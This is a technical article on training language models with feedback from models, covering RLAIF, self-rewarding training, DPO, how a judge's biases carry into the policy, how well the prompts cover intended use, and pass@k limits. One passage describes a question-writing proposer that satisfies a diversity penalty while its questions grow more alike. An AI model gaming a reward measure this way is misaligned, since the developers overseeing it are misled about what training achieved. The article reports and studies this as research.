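# Limits of training language models on their own feedback

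## How a model is trained on its own feedback

Methods for training on model-generated feedback improve a language model using scores, rankings or critiques from a language model. The judging model may be a larger model or the one being trained. Developers use these methods late in a model's development. They first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and finally reward it for answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), long the standard version of this last stage, annotators compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the annotators' preferences with a model's.

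Replacing human feedback with the model's own saves time and money, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that a fluent answer was wrong. How much that matters depends on what happens at each step of training.

### One training round

A round begins with a prompt, a question or task that the developer has collected or had a model write. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt) produces several answers, which differ because they are sampled at random. A judge, the model that evaluates answers, reads the prompt and the answers and either scores each answer or picks the better of two. A judge is called reference-free if it has no known correct answer to compare them with, which is usually the case. The developer turns the judge's scores or choices into a training signal, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so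 that well-rated answers become more probable.

The signal can be a reward, a number that training tries to raise. Some developers use the judge's score directly as the reward. Others collect many of the judge's comparisons, train a smaller reward model to reproduce them, and let that model score the policy's answers. The usual objective has two terms, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write essentially as follows:

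$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its average over the prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference seldom gave. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from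 the reference. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

The policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is easier to read for two answers to the same prompt. Training multiplies the odds of one against the other by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards. Nothing in the expression separates a reward that reflects quality from a reward that the judge gave in error.

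Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Its training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rearranging the formula above expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and drops out when one compares two answers. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of their difference in reward. The loss to minimise is then

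$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The loss uses only the order of the judge's two scores, so it doesn't distinguish a pair scored 5 and 1 from a pair scored 4.1 and 4.0. Slight preferences in the judge can therefore determine the order of as many pairs as strong ones.

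### Where the verdict comes from

Researchers use "self-improvement" for training methods that have rather little in common. The most established one uses a separate model as judge. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 as Constitutional AI, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) classes it as a specialised form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of written principles, the constitution. Preferences generated by a model then help train a reward model, which stays fixed while the policy learns from it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) points out that Constitutional AI left open whether AI feedback could replace human feedback, because its reward model learned from a mixture of both and nobody had compared them directly.

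The policy can also be its own judge, using the same parameters to produce answers and, under a different prompt, to grade them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn, whereas a judge that shares the policy's parameters may improve as the policy does. However, such a judge also has the same gaps in knowledge as the policy.

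A third source of reward is the model's consistency or confidence, with no written verdict. The developer samples many answers to one question and rewards those that agree with the majority, or rewards answers in which the model has high confidence. These rewards tend to cause sharpening, which means concentrating probability on answers the model already favours.

Self-refinement is often grouped with these methods, although it involves no training. In Self-Refine, a procedure from 2023, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, then starts the next question unchanged. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) therefore places such refinement at inference, when the model is in use, and separates it from methods that change the parameters. How much refinement helps is disputed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026)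 puts the absolute improvement from Self-Refine at about 20% over seven tasks, but also cites a finding from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, that models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which simply prompting the model again could account for gains that others had credited to the critique. Showing that a critique helped therefore requires a control in which the model gets a second attempt without a critique.

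### The case for model feedback

The original argument for using model feedback was cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label for a pair of summaries cost 6 US cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a commercial annotation service, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training annotators. Yang and colleagues add that once a model is about as good as the people who supervise it, it may no longer learn much from their feedback. This is a reason to look beyond human labels, but it does not show that the model's own labels are more informative.

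The experimental case has historically rested on two papers, both about models that were surpassed long ago. Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and the judge was the largest. Depending on the task, the judge either wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two answers or chose immediately. The researchers used its probabilities for "1" and "2" as the label, running each comparison twice with the answers in reversed order and averaging the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then used each to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Human raters compared the resulting policies' answers without knowing the automatic scores.

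The researchers also trained two variants with the smallest PaLM 2 as judge. "Same-size RLAIF" kept the reward model, while "direct RLAIF" instead used the judge's score from 1 to 10 as the reward. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won, with estimates for answers of equal length in brackets.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
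| RLHF against SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT | 68% (59%) | not tested |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% (65%) | 66% |

On harmless dialogue, the raters judged each answer separately and found 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. In the helpful-dialogue run of direct RLAIF, the judge and the initial policy were exactly the same model, so the run is a clean example of a model improving by training on its own judgments. People, rather than another model, confirmed the improvement.

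Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and correcting for length (the figures in brackets) removes more than half of their lead over an even score. This happened as much with human labels as with AI labels, so it is not a problem specific to AI feedback. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is therefore more reliable than the measured size of either gain.

Yuan and colleagues went further and let the policy judge its own answers over several rounds. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. A fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy sampled four answers to each. The policy then graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair unless they tied. The researchers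 trained the next model with DPO on 3,964 such pairs, then used that model to produce 6,942 pairs for training the one after it.

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model also became a somewhat better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it received no further examples of evaluation.

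Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the gain, as the average length rose from 1,092 to 2,552. Blind human ratings agreed with GPT-4's, but they covered only 50 instructions and the raters were the authors themselves. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first model and the last. The researchers concluded that the training mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had. They tested only one setting and did not evaluate safety.

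### Use in 2025 and 2026

Model feedback has since become a routine part of training production models. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The company says Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, including answers that follow the constitution and rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. Anthropic traces the practice to its use of Constitutional AI in 2023 and says the approach has changed a good deal since. The announcement establishes that the company uses model rankings, but it contains no measurements, so it does not show how much they contribute.

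Moonshot AI explains on its Kimi website that it trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 (2025) with verifiable rewards on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics and competition programming. On tasks a program can't check, such as writing a research report, the model acts as its own critic and grades its answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Moonshot uses answers to the checkable tasks to keep the critic up to date, so the model's grading is tied to an outside check. K2 also learned from simulated tool-use sessions that a language model had filtered.

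Rubrics have become common in research too. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, includes a small run that trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The mean training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 while the average answer became a third shorter, so training on a judge's scores need not produce longer answers. The figure of 30 is probably a little too high, since it comes from the best of ten checkpoints, selected on those same prompts. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has the policy grade its own answers and reports lower training cost and better results on hard tasks, but only on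 HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

### Random and systematic error

Every judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the policy depends on whether they recur in the same direction. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to every long answer, whatever its quality, and its scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. On a single answer, the random variation is typically much larger than the bonus, so someone reading a handful of verdicts would probably never notice the bias. Averaging over 10,000 independent labels reduces the standard error to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$ but leaves the 0.3-point bias unchanged.

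Asking the same judge again likewise reduces random variation but does not correct a consistent preference. Yuan and colleagues averaged three gradings per answer, which leaves any preference that all three share. Lee and colleagues instead reversed the order of the answers and averaged the results. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first favours the other answer after the swap, so the average largely cancels the bias. But this method requires knowing the cause of the error beforehand, and few biases can be reversed as easily as the order of two answers.

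The distinction may also explain why a poor judge can still be useful. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time and the largest 78.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the policy trained with the small judge won 68% of its comparisons with SFT, and the policy trained with the large judge won 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One would expect this if much of the small judge's error was random and averaged out over the training set, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

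Systematic error in the judge carries over to the policy. In inheritance, the policy acquires the judge's tendency at about the strength it had in the judge. In bias amplification, the tendency is stronger after training than before. The formula for the optimal policy shows how amplification can happen. Suppose the policy gives a long and a short answer of equal quality equally often, and the judge's bonus for length is again 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this judge prefers the long answer in 57% of comparisons. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$, so the policy ends up giving it 57% of the time, which is inheritance. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the same bias in the judge multiplies the odds by $e^{3}\approx20$, and the policy gives the long answer 95% of the time.

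Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so these shares are illustrations rather than forecasts. They do show that measuring the finished policy is not enough to tell which of the two happened. One must also know the judge's tendency and the policy's original tendency. Lee and colleagues warned of both effects without measuring either, and recommended that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

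### Where the limits arise

The prompts and sampled answers limit what a round can teach before the judge reads anything. If no prompt covers a subject, the judge gives no verdicts on it. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is why their gains in reasoning were small, since few of their seed prompts called for any. Sampling limits the round further, because the judge can reward only answers that the policy produces. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer once in a million attempts. Under the formula, a reward advantage of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply that answer's odds by about 22,000, but with four samples per prompt, the chance that it appears at all is about four in a million.

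When training data on a subject is scarce, the judge's verdicts become less reliable. The judge and the policy have usually learned from similar text, so the policy makes more mistakes on that subject and the judge is less able to catch them. A specialised judge can help where a general one lacks the domain knowledge, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods. A policy that judges itself cannot draw on a separate model's knowledge in this way.

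The judge's biases also enter at the verdict, but the update amplifies them, and $\beta$ determines how far a bias of a given size can move the policy. Another round can amplify them further. If the developer uses the shifted policy as the new reference and the judge still gives the long answer a bonus of 0.3, a second round at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds by 20 again, making the long answer 400 times as likely as the short one.

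## Choosing the prompts and sampling the answers

The developer decides which prompts to train on and how many answers to sample for each. Both decisions limit the policy even when every verdict is correct.

### Tasks that no prompt represents

The training objective averages the reward over the prompts in the collection $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose the developer sorts these prompts by task, and a share $w_t$ of them belongs to task $t$. The objective then splits into one term per task:

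$$J(\pi)=\sum_t w_t\,J_t(\pi)$$

Here $J_t(\pi)$ is the average reward on task $t$ minus the KL penalty on that task. A task with $w_t=0$ drops out of the sum, but the policy may still behave differently on it after training, because the same parameters produce the answers to every task and an update for one task affects others. This generalisation can help or harm, and the judge's scores don't show which, because the judge scores no answers from that task. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) writes the KL penalty as an average over the same training prompts, so the penalty does nothing to keep the policy near the reference on a task that the prompts leave out.

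Even a random sample of real use leaves out rare tasks. If a task makes up 0.1% of use, the probability that $n$ random prompts contain no example of it is $0.999^n$, which is 0.37 for 1,000 prompts and 0.007 for 5,000. If 100 such tasks together make up a tenth of all use, a random sample of 1,000 prompts misses about 37 of them on average. A sample of 5,000 misses fewer than one on average, but it contains only about five prompts for each task. With four answers per prompt, the policy learns directly about each task from only about 20 verdicts.

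*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives one measurement of how much generalisation makes up for missing prompts. The researchers had Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, write its own training questions from documents, and they varied the documents. Before this training, the model averaged 40.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks and 27.9% on four general reasoning benchmarks.

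| Documents used for training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General reasoning only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Each set of documents added 9 to 13 points on its own subject and 2 to 4 on the other, so the training generalised, but weakly. The mixture did worse on each subject than the documents devoted to it, as expected when two subjects share a fixed amount of training. The paper reports an overall average of 44.9% for the mixture and 43.2% for mathematics alone. However, recomputing the mathematics figure from the averages in the table gives 44.8%, so the mixture seems to have produced a better balance rather than a higher total.

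Part of the spillover may come from learning how to present an answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on algebra problems that it wrote itself, and its accuracy on a separate test rose from 44.0% to 60.0%. When they rewarded only the correct format, accuracy still rose to 55.3%, so about 70% of the gain required no judgement of correctness. On three-digit multiplication, however, the format reward accounted for less than a quarter of the gain. A developer who sees improvement on an untrained task should run the format-only control before concluding that the model has learned anything about the task.

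### Where prompts come from

Prompts collected from users are the most direct evidence of what people want from a model. But they miss requests that users have given up on because the current model handles them badly, and planned uses that have no users yet. Prompts that people write specifically for a dataset have a different bias. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) observed in *SELF-INSTRUCT* that people writing instruction data tend to write popular research tasks and miss much of the variety in real use.

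Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 extend a set of 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates had written. To generate new tasks, they repeatedly showed the model eight instructions, six written by humans and two it had written earlier. They kept a new instruction only if its similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. This produced 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these instructions and its own answers to them raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human data, scored 40.8.

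Increasing the number of instructions beyond about 16,000 hardly improved human ratings on 252 new tasks written with ordinary users in mind. Replacing GPT-3's answers with those of a better model raised performance by another 10%, so by then the quality of the answers limited performance more than their number did. In a sample of 200 generated examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

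Wang and colleagues also warned that the gains might go mostly to tasks that are common in pretraining text, leaving the model brittle on uncommon or creative instructions. They expected this but did not measure it. The concern is plausible because sampling can easily miss rare tasks. If the generating model writes a certain kind of task once in a million attempts, a set of 52,445 instructions has only about a 5% chance of including it. The bias also appeared within tasks. When GPT-3 wrote examples for detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences, so the researchers had it choose the label first and then write a sentence to match. A developer can also choose the subject or language first, if someone has listed the options.

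Another approach, Ye and colleagues' eva, changes the prompts as the policy learns. The policy answers each prompt several times, and a fixed reward model scores the answers. The method uses the gap between the best and worst scores to estimate how much the policy could still learn from that prompt. It then samples prompts in proportion to this gap and uses a language model to rewrite them into harder or broader variants.

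The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an open-weight model from Google, with DPO on 10,000 prompts. This brought its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, to 51.6%. A further round of training raised the win rate to 60.1% with rewritten prompts and to 59.8% with new, mostly human-written prompts. With three other training methods, the rewritten prompts beat the new ones by 1.2 to 6.1 points. On the broader AlpacaEval 2.0, neither set of prompts improved the DPO model's score by as much as one point. Rewriting can therefore substitute for collecting more human prompts, at least on difficult questions.

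The rewritten prompts also drifted towards mathematics and coding over successive iterations. This suits a coding assistant, but it leaves a general one with less training for other uses. The selection rule may be partly responsible, because a wide gap in scores can reflect the judge's preferences as well as the policy's room to improve. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, a prompt that produces answers of very different lengths will look informative. Ye and colleagues assumed that the reward model was accurate, and they acknowledge that new prompts can fall outside the range it was trained to score.

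A proposer, a model trained to write questions for the policy, needs no starting collection of questions. Chen and colleagues gave theirs only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and used the same model as proposer and solver. They rewarded the proposer when the solver's answers neither all agreed nor all differed, which discouraged questions that were too easy or too hard. Using the majority answer in place of the correct one, they raised accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79.1% to 94.8%. This figure is somewhat inflated because they report the best test result reached during each run.

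Chen and colleagues also had the model write 6,400 problems before training, 16 at a time, with an instruction to vary the difficulty. These problems were less diverse than those it wrote one at a time during training, and the policy learned less from them. The researchers suggest that models are poor at following instructions to be diverse and benefit from adapting to the solver's results. But writing problems in batches may have done more harm than the lack of adaptation. In their own data, a proposer that wrote problems one at a time but was never updated still took accuracy to 93.4%, within the variation between runs.

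Documents give the proposer material for questions it would not otherwise write. In Liu and colleagues' method, one model again plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage, writes a question and extracts the answer from the text. As solver, it sees only the question. In one comparison, using a collection of 20,000 documents raised the average over the 11 benchmarks from 35.8% to 43.9%, while the same method without documents reached 40.7%, about 60% of the improvement. The remainder can't be attributed to wider coverage alone, because the passages also supplied more reliable answers to check against.

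For a developer worried about coverage, the main advantage of documents is control over their subjects. The developer can count how many documents concern tax law or plumbing and add more, but cannot easily find out which subjects a proposer would never cover by itself.

### Prompts that only look diverse

Training a model to follow instructions also makes its output less varied. In *BARE* (2025), Zhu, Asawa and colleagues found that base models, which have not had this training, gave more diverse output than instruction-tuned models. Base models also make more mistakes, so the researchers had a base model write the drafts and an instruction-tuned model improve them.

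Rewarding a proposer for variety doesn't necessarily help, because the proposer can satisfy the measure without usefully varying the questions. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in R-Zero, a 2025 method in which a proposer writes mathematics questions for a solver. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. This penalty fell during training even though the questions were becoming more alike.

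Li and colleagues describe two "diversity illusions". The local illusion arises because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds without penalty. The surface illusion arises because R-Zero compares wording, so a problem about the legs of chickens and rabbits looks different from one about the wheels of vehicles, even though the same pair of equations solves both. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to detect duplicates and found that the share of R-Zero's new questions that matched an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

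To counter the local illusion, Li and colleagues keep a memory of past questions. The proposer loses reward if a new question is too similar to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. To counter the surface illusion, a second model translates each question into a short program, replacing concrete things such as apples with variables. They then compare the programs instead of the wording. They acknowledge that this may not work for tasks that are hard to express as code, which include most writing and advice.

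With both remedies, the share of new questions that duplicated old ones fell from 59% to 53% during training. That is a clear improvement on R-Zero, but still more than half. On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average over seven mathematics benchmarks reached 52.6% after five rounds. R-Zero peaked at 49.1% and then fell to 42.9%, almost back to the base model's 42.6%. The advantage was smaller on the 8-billion-parameter version, where R-Diverse led the best competing method by 0.4 points.

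Basing questions on documents does not prevent repetition either. *CasePlay* (2026) applied document-based training to 4,281 medical case reports, each describing a patient from first symptoms to outcome. With SPICE's method, the proposer kept returning to the most conspicuous evidence, and its questions never covered more than about a third of the source material. When a proposer could choose its own focus, 64.5% of its questions were about diagnosis, although the reports also covered treatment, disease mechanisms and outcomes.

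To spread the questions out, the researchers had the model extract up to four "knowledge points" from each report, such as the progression of a symptom, and assigned them to the proposer in rotation. This raised coverage of the source material from 33% to 42%. Allowing eight points raised it only to 43%, and accuracy fell because the points became too fine-grained or too similar.

A question can also be suitably difficult and still teach little. *CasePlay* examined SPICE's medical questions that the solver answered correctly half the time and rated 31.3% of them as poor, meaning they scored 0.6 or less on a rubric for reasoning and answer options. Training on a random selection of the half-correct questions raised average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on the better ones raised it to 64.3%. *CasePlay*'s full method therefore also rewards the proposer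 for question quality.

The next table shows what each remedy added. Each row compares a complete method with a version that lacks one component.

| Component | Benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting prompts to rewrite by their score gap (Ye and colleagues) | Arena-Hard | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Writing questions from documents (Liu and colleagues) | 11 mathematics and reasoning benchmarks | 40.7% | 43.9% |
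| Remembering earlier questions (Li and colleagues) | 7 mathematics benchmarks | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Comparing questions by solution method (Li and colleagues) | 7 mathematics benchmarks | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Rotating knowledge points (*CasePlay*) | 7 medical benchmarks | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Rewarding question quality (*CasePlay*) | 7 medical benchmarks | 64.3% | 66.2% |

The gains range from one to about three points, but they come from different models and benchmarks, so ranking them means little. The medical results suggest that documents matter more where the model's own knowledge is limited. R-Zero, whose proposer reads no documents, lowered average accuracy on the medical benchmarks from 63.1% to 62.4%. A weakness of the reward for question quality is that the model in training supplies the ratings. That model's average ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a separate model,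 but the correlation was only 0.63 for the quality of the answer options, which depends more on medical knowledge.

### How many answers to sample

The number of samples determines how often the judge has a correct answer to reward. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the probability that $k$ independent samples include at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of this quantity over a set of problems is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With a success rate of 1%, eight samples include a correct answer 7.7% of the time, and 256 samples do so 92% of the time. Generating and judging 256 samples takes 32 times as much compute as eight.

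In the other 92.3% of cases, all eight answers are wrong, and the effect on training depends on the feedback. A program that checks answers gives each of them zero. Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, so they make no update when all the rewards are equal, and the computation is wasted. A reference-free judge will usually give the eight wrong answers different scores. Training then favours whichever wrong answer the judge prefers, which can teach the policy errors, and the preference may reflect only length or confidence.

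Choosing questions of medium difficulty can get more from a small number of samples. If the policy is right half the time, eight answers include both correct and incorrect ones in 99.2% of cases. This is why the proposers described above get the most reward for questions that divide the solver's answers. Under the reward that Liu and colleagues use, a question with a 50% success rate gets the maximum of 1, one with a 10% rate gets about 0.28, and one with a 1% rate gets about 0.06.

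This rule conflicts with the aim of broad coverage. A proposer that follows it will avoid tasks on which the policy nearly always fails, and those may be where the policy most needs training. The developer can reserve part of the prompt collection for these tasks and sample more answers to them. Easier versions of the same tasks also help, because they raise $p$ enough for a practical number of samples to include an answer worth rewarding.

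### Whether training can go beyond the base model

Sampling more answers helps only if the model can produce a correct one. Researchers disagree about whether training can extend the set of problems a model can solve, and most of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. These rewards are essentially correct, so the limits seen in these studies do not come from faulty feedback. A model trained on its own judgements faces the same limits as well as those of its judgement.

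Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly made the model find its existing solutions more reliably. Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, could add new solutions.

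*The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason. Training of this kind rescales the reference policy's probabilities, so it cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero to anything, so in practice the limit depends on the number of samples. In the paper's experiments, training occasionally enabled models to find new correct answers, but more often they lost correct answers they could find before.

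The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows, a pattern known as pass@k inversion. Suppose half the problems on a test are easier and half are harder. The base model solves the easier ones in 30% of attempts and the harder ones in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
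| Trained model | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but it is a worse starting point for further training on the harder problems because it now solves them too rarely for sampling to turn up solutions.

This loss must arise in the training process, from finite samples and shared parameters, because the objective does not require it. If the rewards are correct, the optimal policy gives correct answers at least as much probability as before on every training prompt, so its pass@k on those prompts cannot be lower for any $k$. But if a prompt has two correct solutions and the policy samples only the common one, the update raises that solution's probability and lowers the other's. Updates for easy problems can also change how the model approaches hard ones.

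Some of the reported narrowing may therefore be due to overtraining, meaning too many updates on prompts from which the policy has little left to learn. If so, earlier versions of the policy should match or beat the base model at large $k$, and only later versions should fall behind. If the base model instead sets a fixed boundary, the policy should not solve problems beyond it at any stage of training. A developer can check which explanation fits by saving the policy at regular intervals and measuring pass@k for each version.

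*ProRL* (2025), a study from NVIDIA, is evidence against a fixed boundary. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference policy. The trained model outperformed the original across a wide range of $k$ and solved some kinds of problem on which the original had failed in every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the original was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the original was already strong, performance at large $k$ stayed level or declined.

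Pass@k also overstates ability when correct answers are easy to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition used in many of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has about a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts. A base model whose answers vary widely benefits more from lucky guesses than a trained model whose answers agree. Comparisons at large $k$ are more convincing on programming problems with thorough tests, or when someone has checked the reasoning as well as the answer.

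The evidence suggests that the limit is more practical than absolute. Training can extend what a model solves when the prompts are varied and the model sometimes gets at least part of a task right. Long training on a narrow set of prompts tends to improve the model's first attempt but reduce the range of solutions it produces. If the model never succeeds in several hundred attempts, worked examples from people or a stronger model are a better use of effort than more rounds of the same training.

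### Comparing the training prompts with the intended use

A developer can look for gaps in coverage before training. The following procedure needs a sample of real or expected requests and some questions with known answers.

1. Collect at least 1,000 requests that represent the intended use, and label each one by task, subject and language. If the product has no users yet, ask the people who are going to use it to write requests. A category that does not appear in 1,000 random requests could still make up as much as 0.3% of use (the upper 95% limit), so add by hand any rare category in which errors would be costly.

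2. Label the training prompts in the same way and count them. If $u_t$ is the share of intended use in category $t$, $n_t$ is the number of training prompts in it and $m$ is the smallest number considered useful, coverage is
$$C=\sum_t u_t\,\mathbf{1}[n_t\ge m]$$
where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose use consists of 50% coding, 30% data analysis, 15% legal drafting and 5% questions in Welsh. If the 10,000 training prompts include 100 on legal drafting and none in Welsh, and $m$ is 50, coverage is 95%.

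3. Compare the shares as well, because a high value of $C$ can hide an imbalance. Legal drafting makes up 15% of use in this example but only 1% of training. Giving those 100 prompts more weight would correct the proportion without adding any variety, so new prompts are better. No weighting can help with Welsh, which has no prompts at all.

4. Check for hidden repetition. Take 100 prompts from each large category and count how many different methods or pieces of knowledge they require, ignoring names, numbers and settings. If the prompts come from documents, also record which parts of the documents the questions use. When a model generates prompts during training, repeat this check after every round and compare the new prompts with all earlier ones.

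5. Measure what the policy can already do. For each category, sample 256 answers to a few dozen questions with known answers, and calculate pass@1, pass@8 and pass@256. If pass@8 is high, ordinary sampling will give the judge something correct to reward. If only pass@256 is high, use more samples or easier versions of the task. If pass@256 is close to zero, obtain worked examples before training on feedback.

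6. Set aside some real requests from every category, including those that the training prompts leave out. After training, compare the policy with its starting point on these requests, at one attempt and at many. Use known answers or human ratings for the comparison, because the judge that supplied the reward may share the policy's mistakes.

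## Finding subjects on which the model knows too little

A prompt collection that covers every intended use can still include subjects that the policy learned very little about. Few of the answers sampled on these subjects will be correct, and a judge trained on similar text may not recognise the ones that are. Before relying on a model's feedback, a developer therefore needs to find the subjects, languages and types of task that were rare in the model's training data.

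### Why models forget rare facts

During pretraining, each appearance of a fact shifts the model's parameters slightly towards it. A fact that appears in 100,000 documents has this effect 10,000 times as often as one that appears in ten, and updates from other text can undo the rarer fact's effect between appearances. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that next-token prediction also favours safe guesses. When a text is about an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France, a model can reduce its average error by predicting that they were a peasant. Errors about rare facts therefore tend to look plausible.

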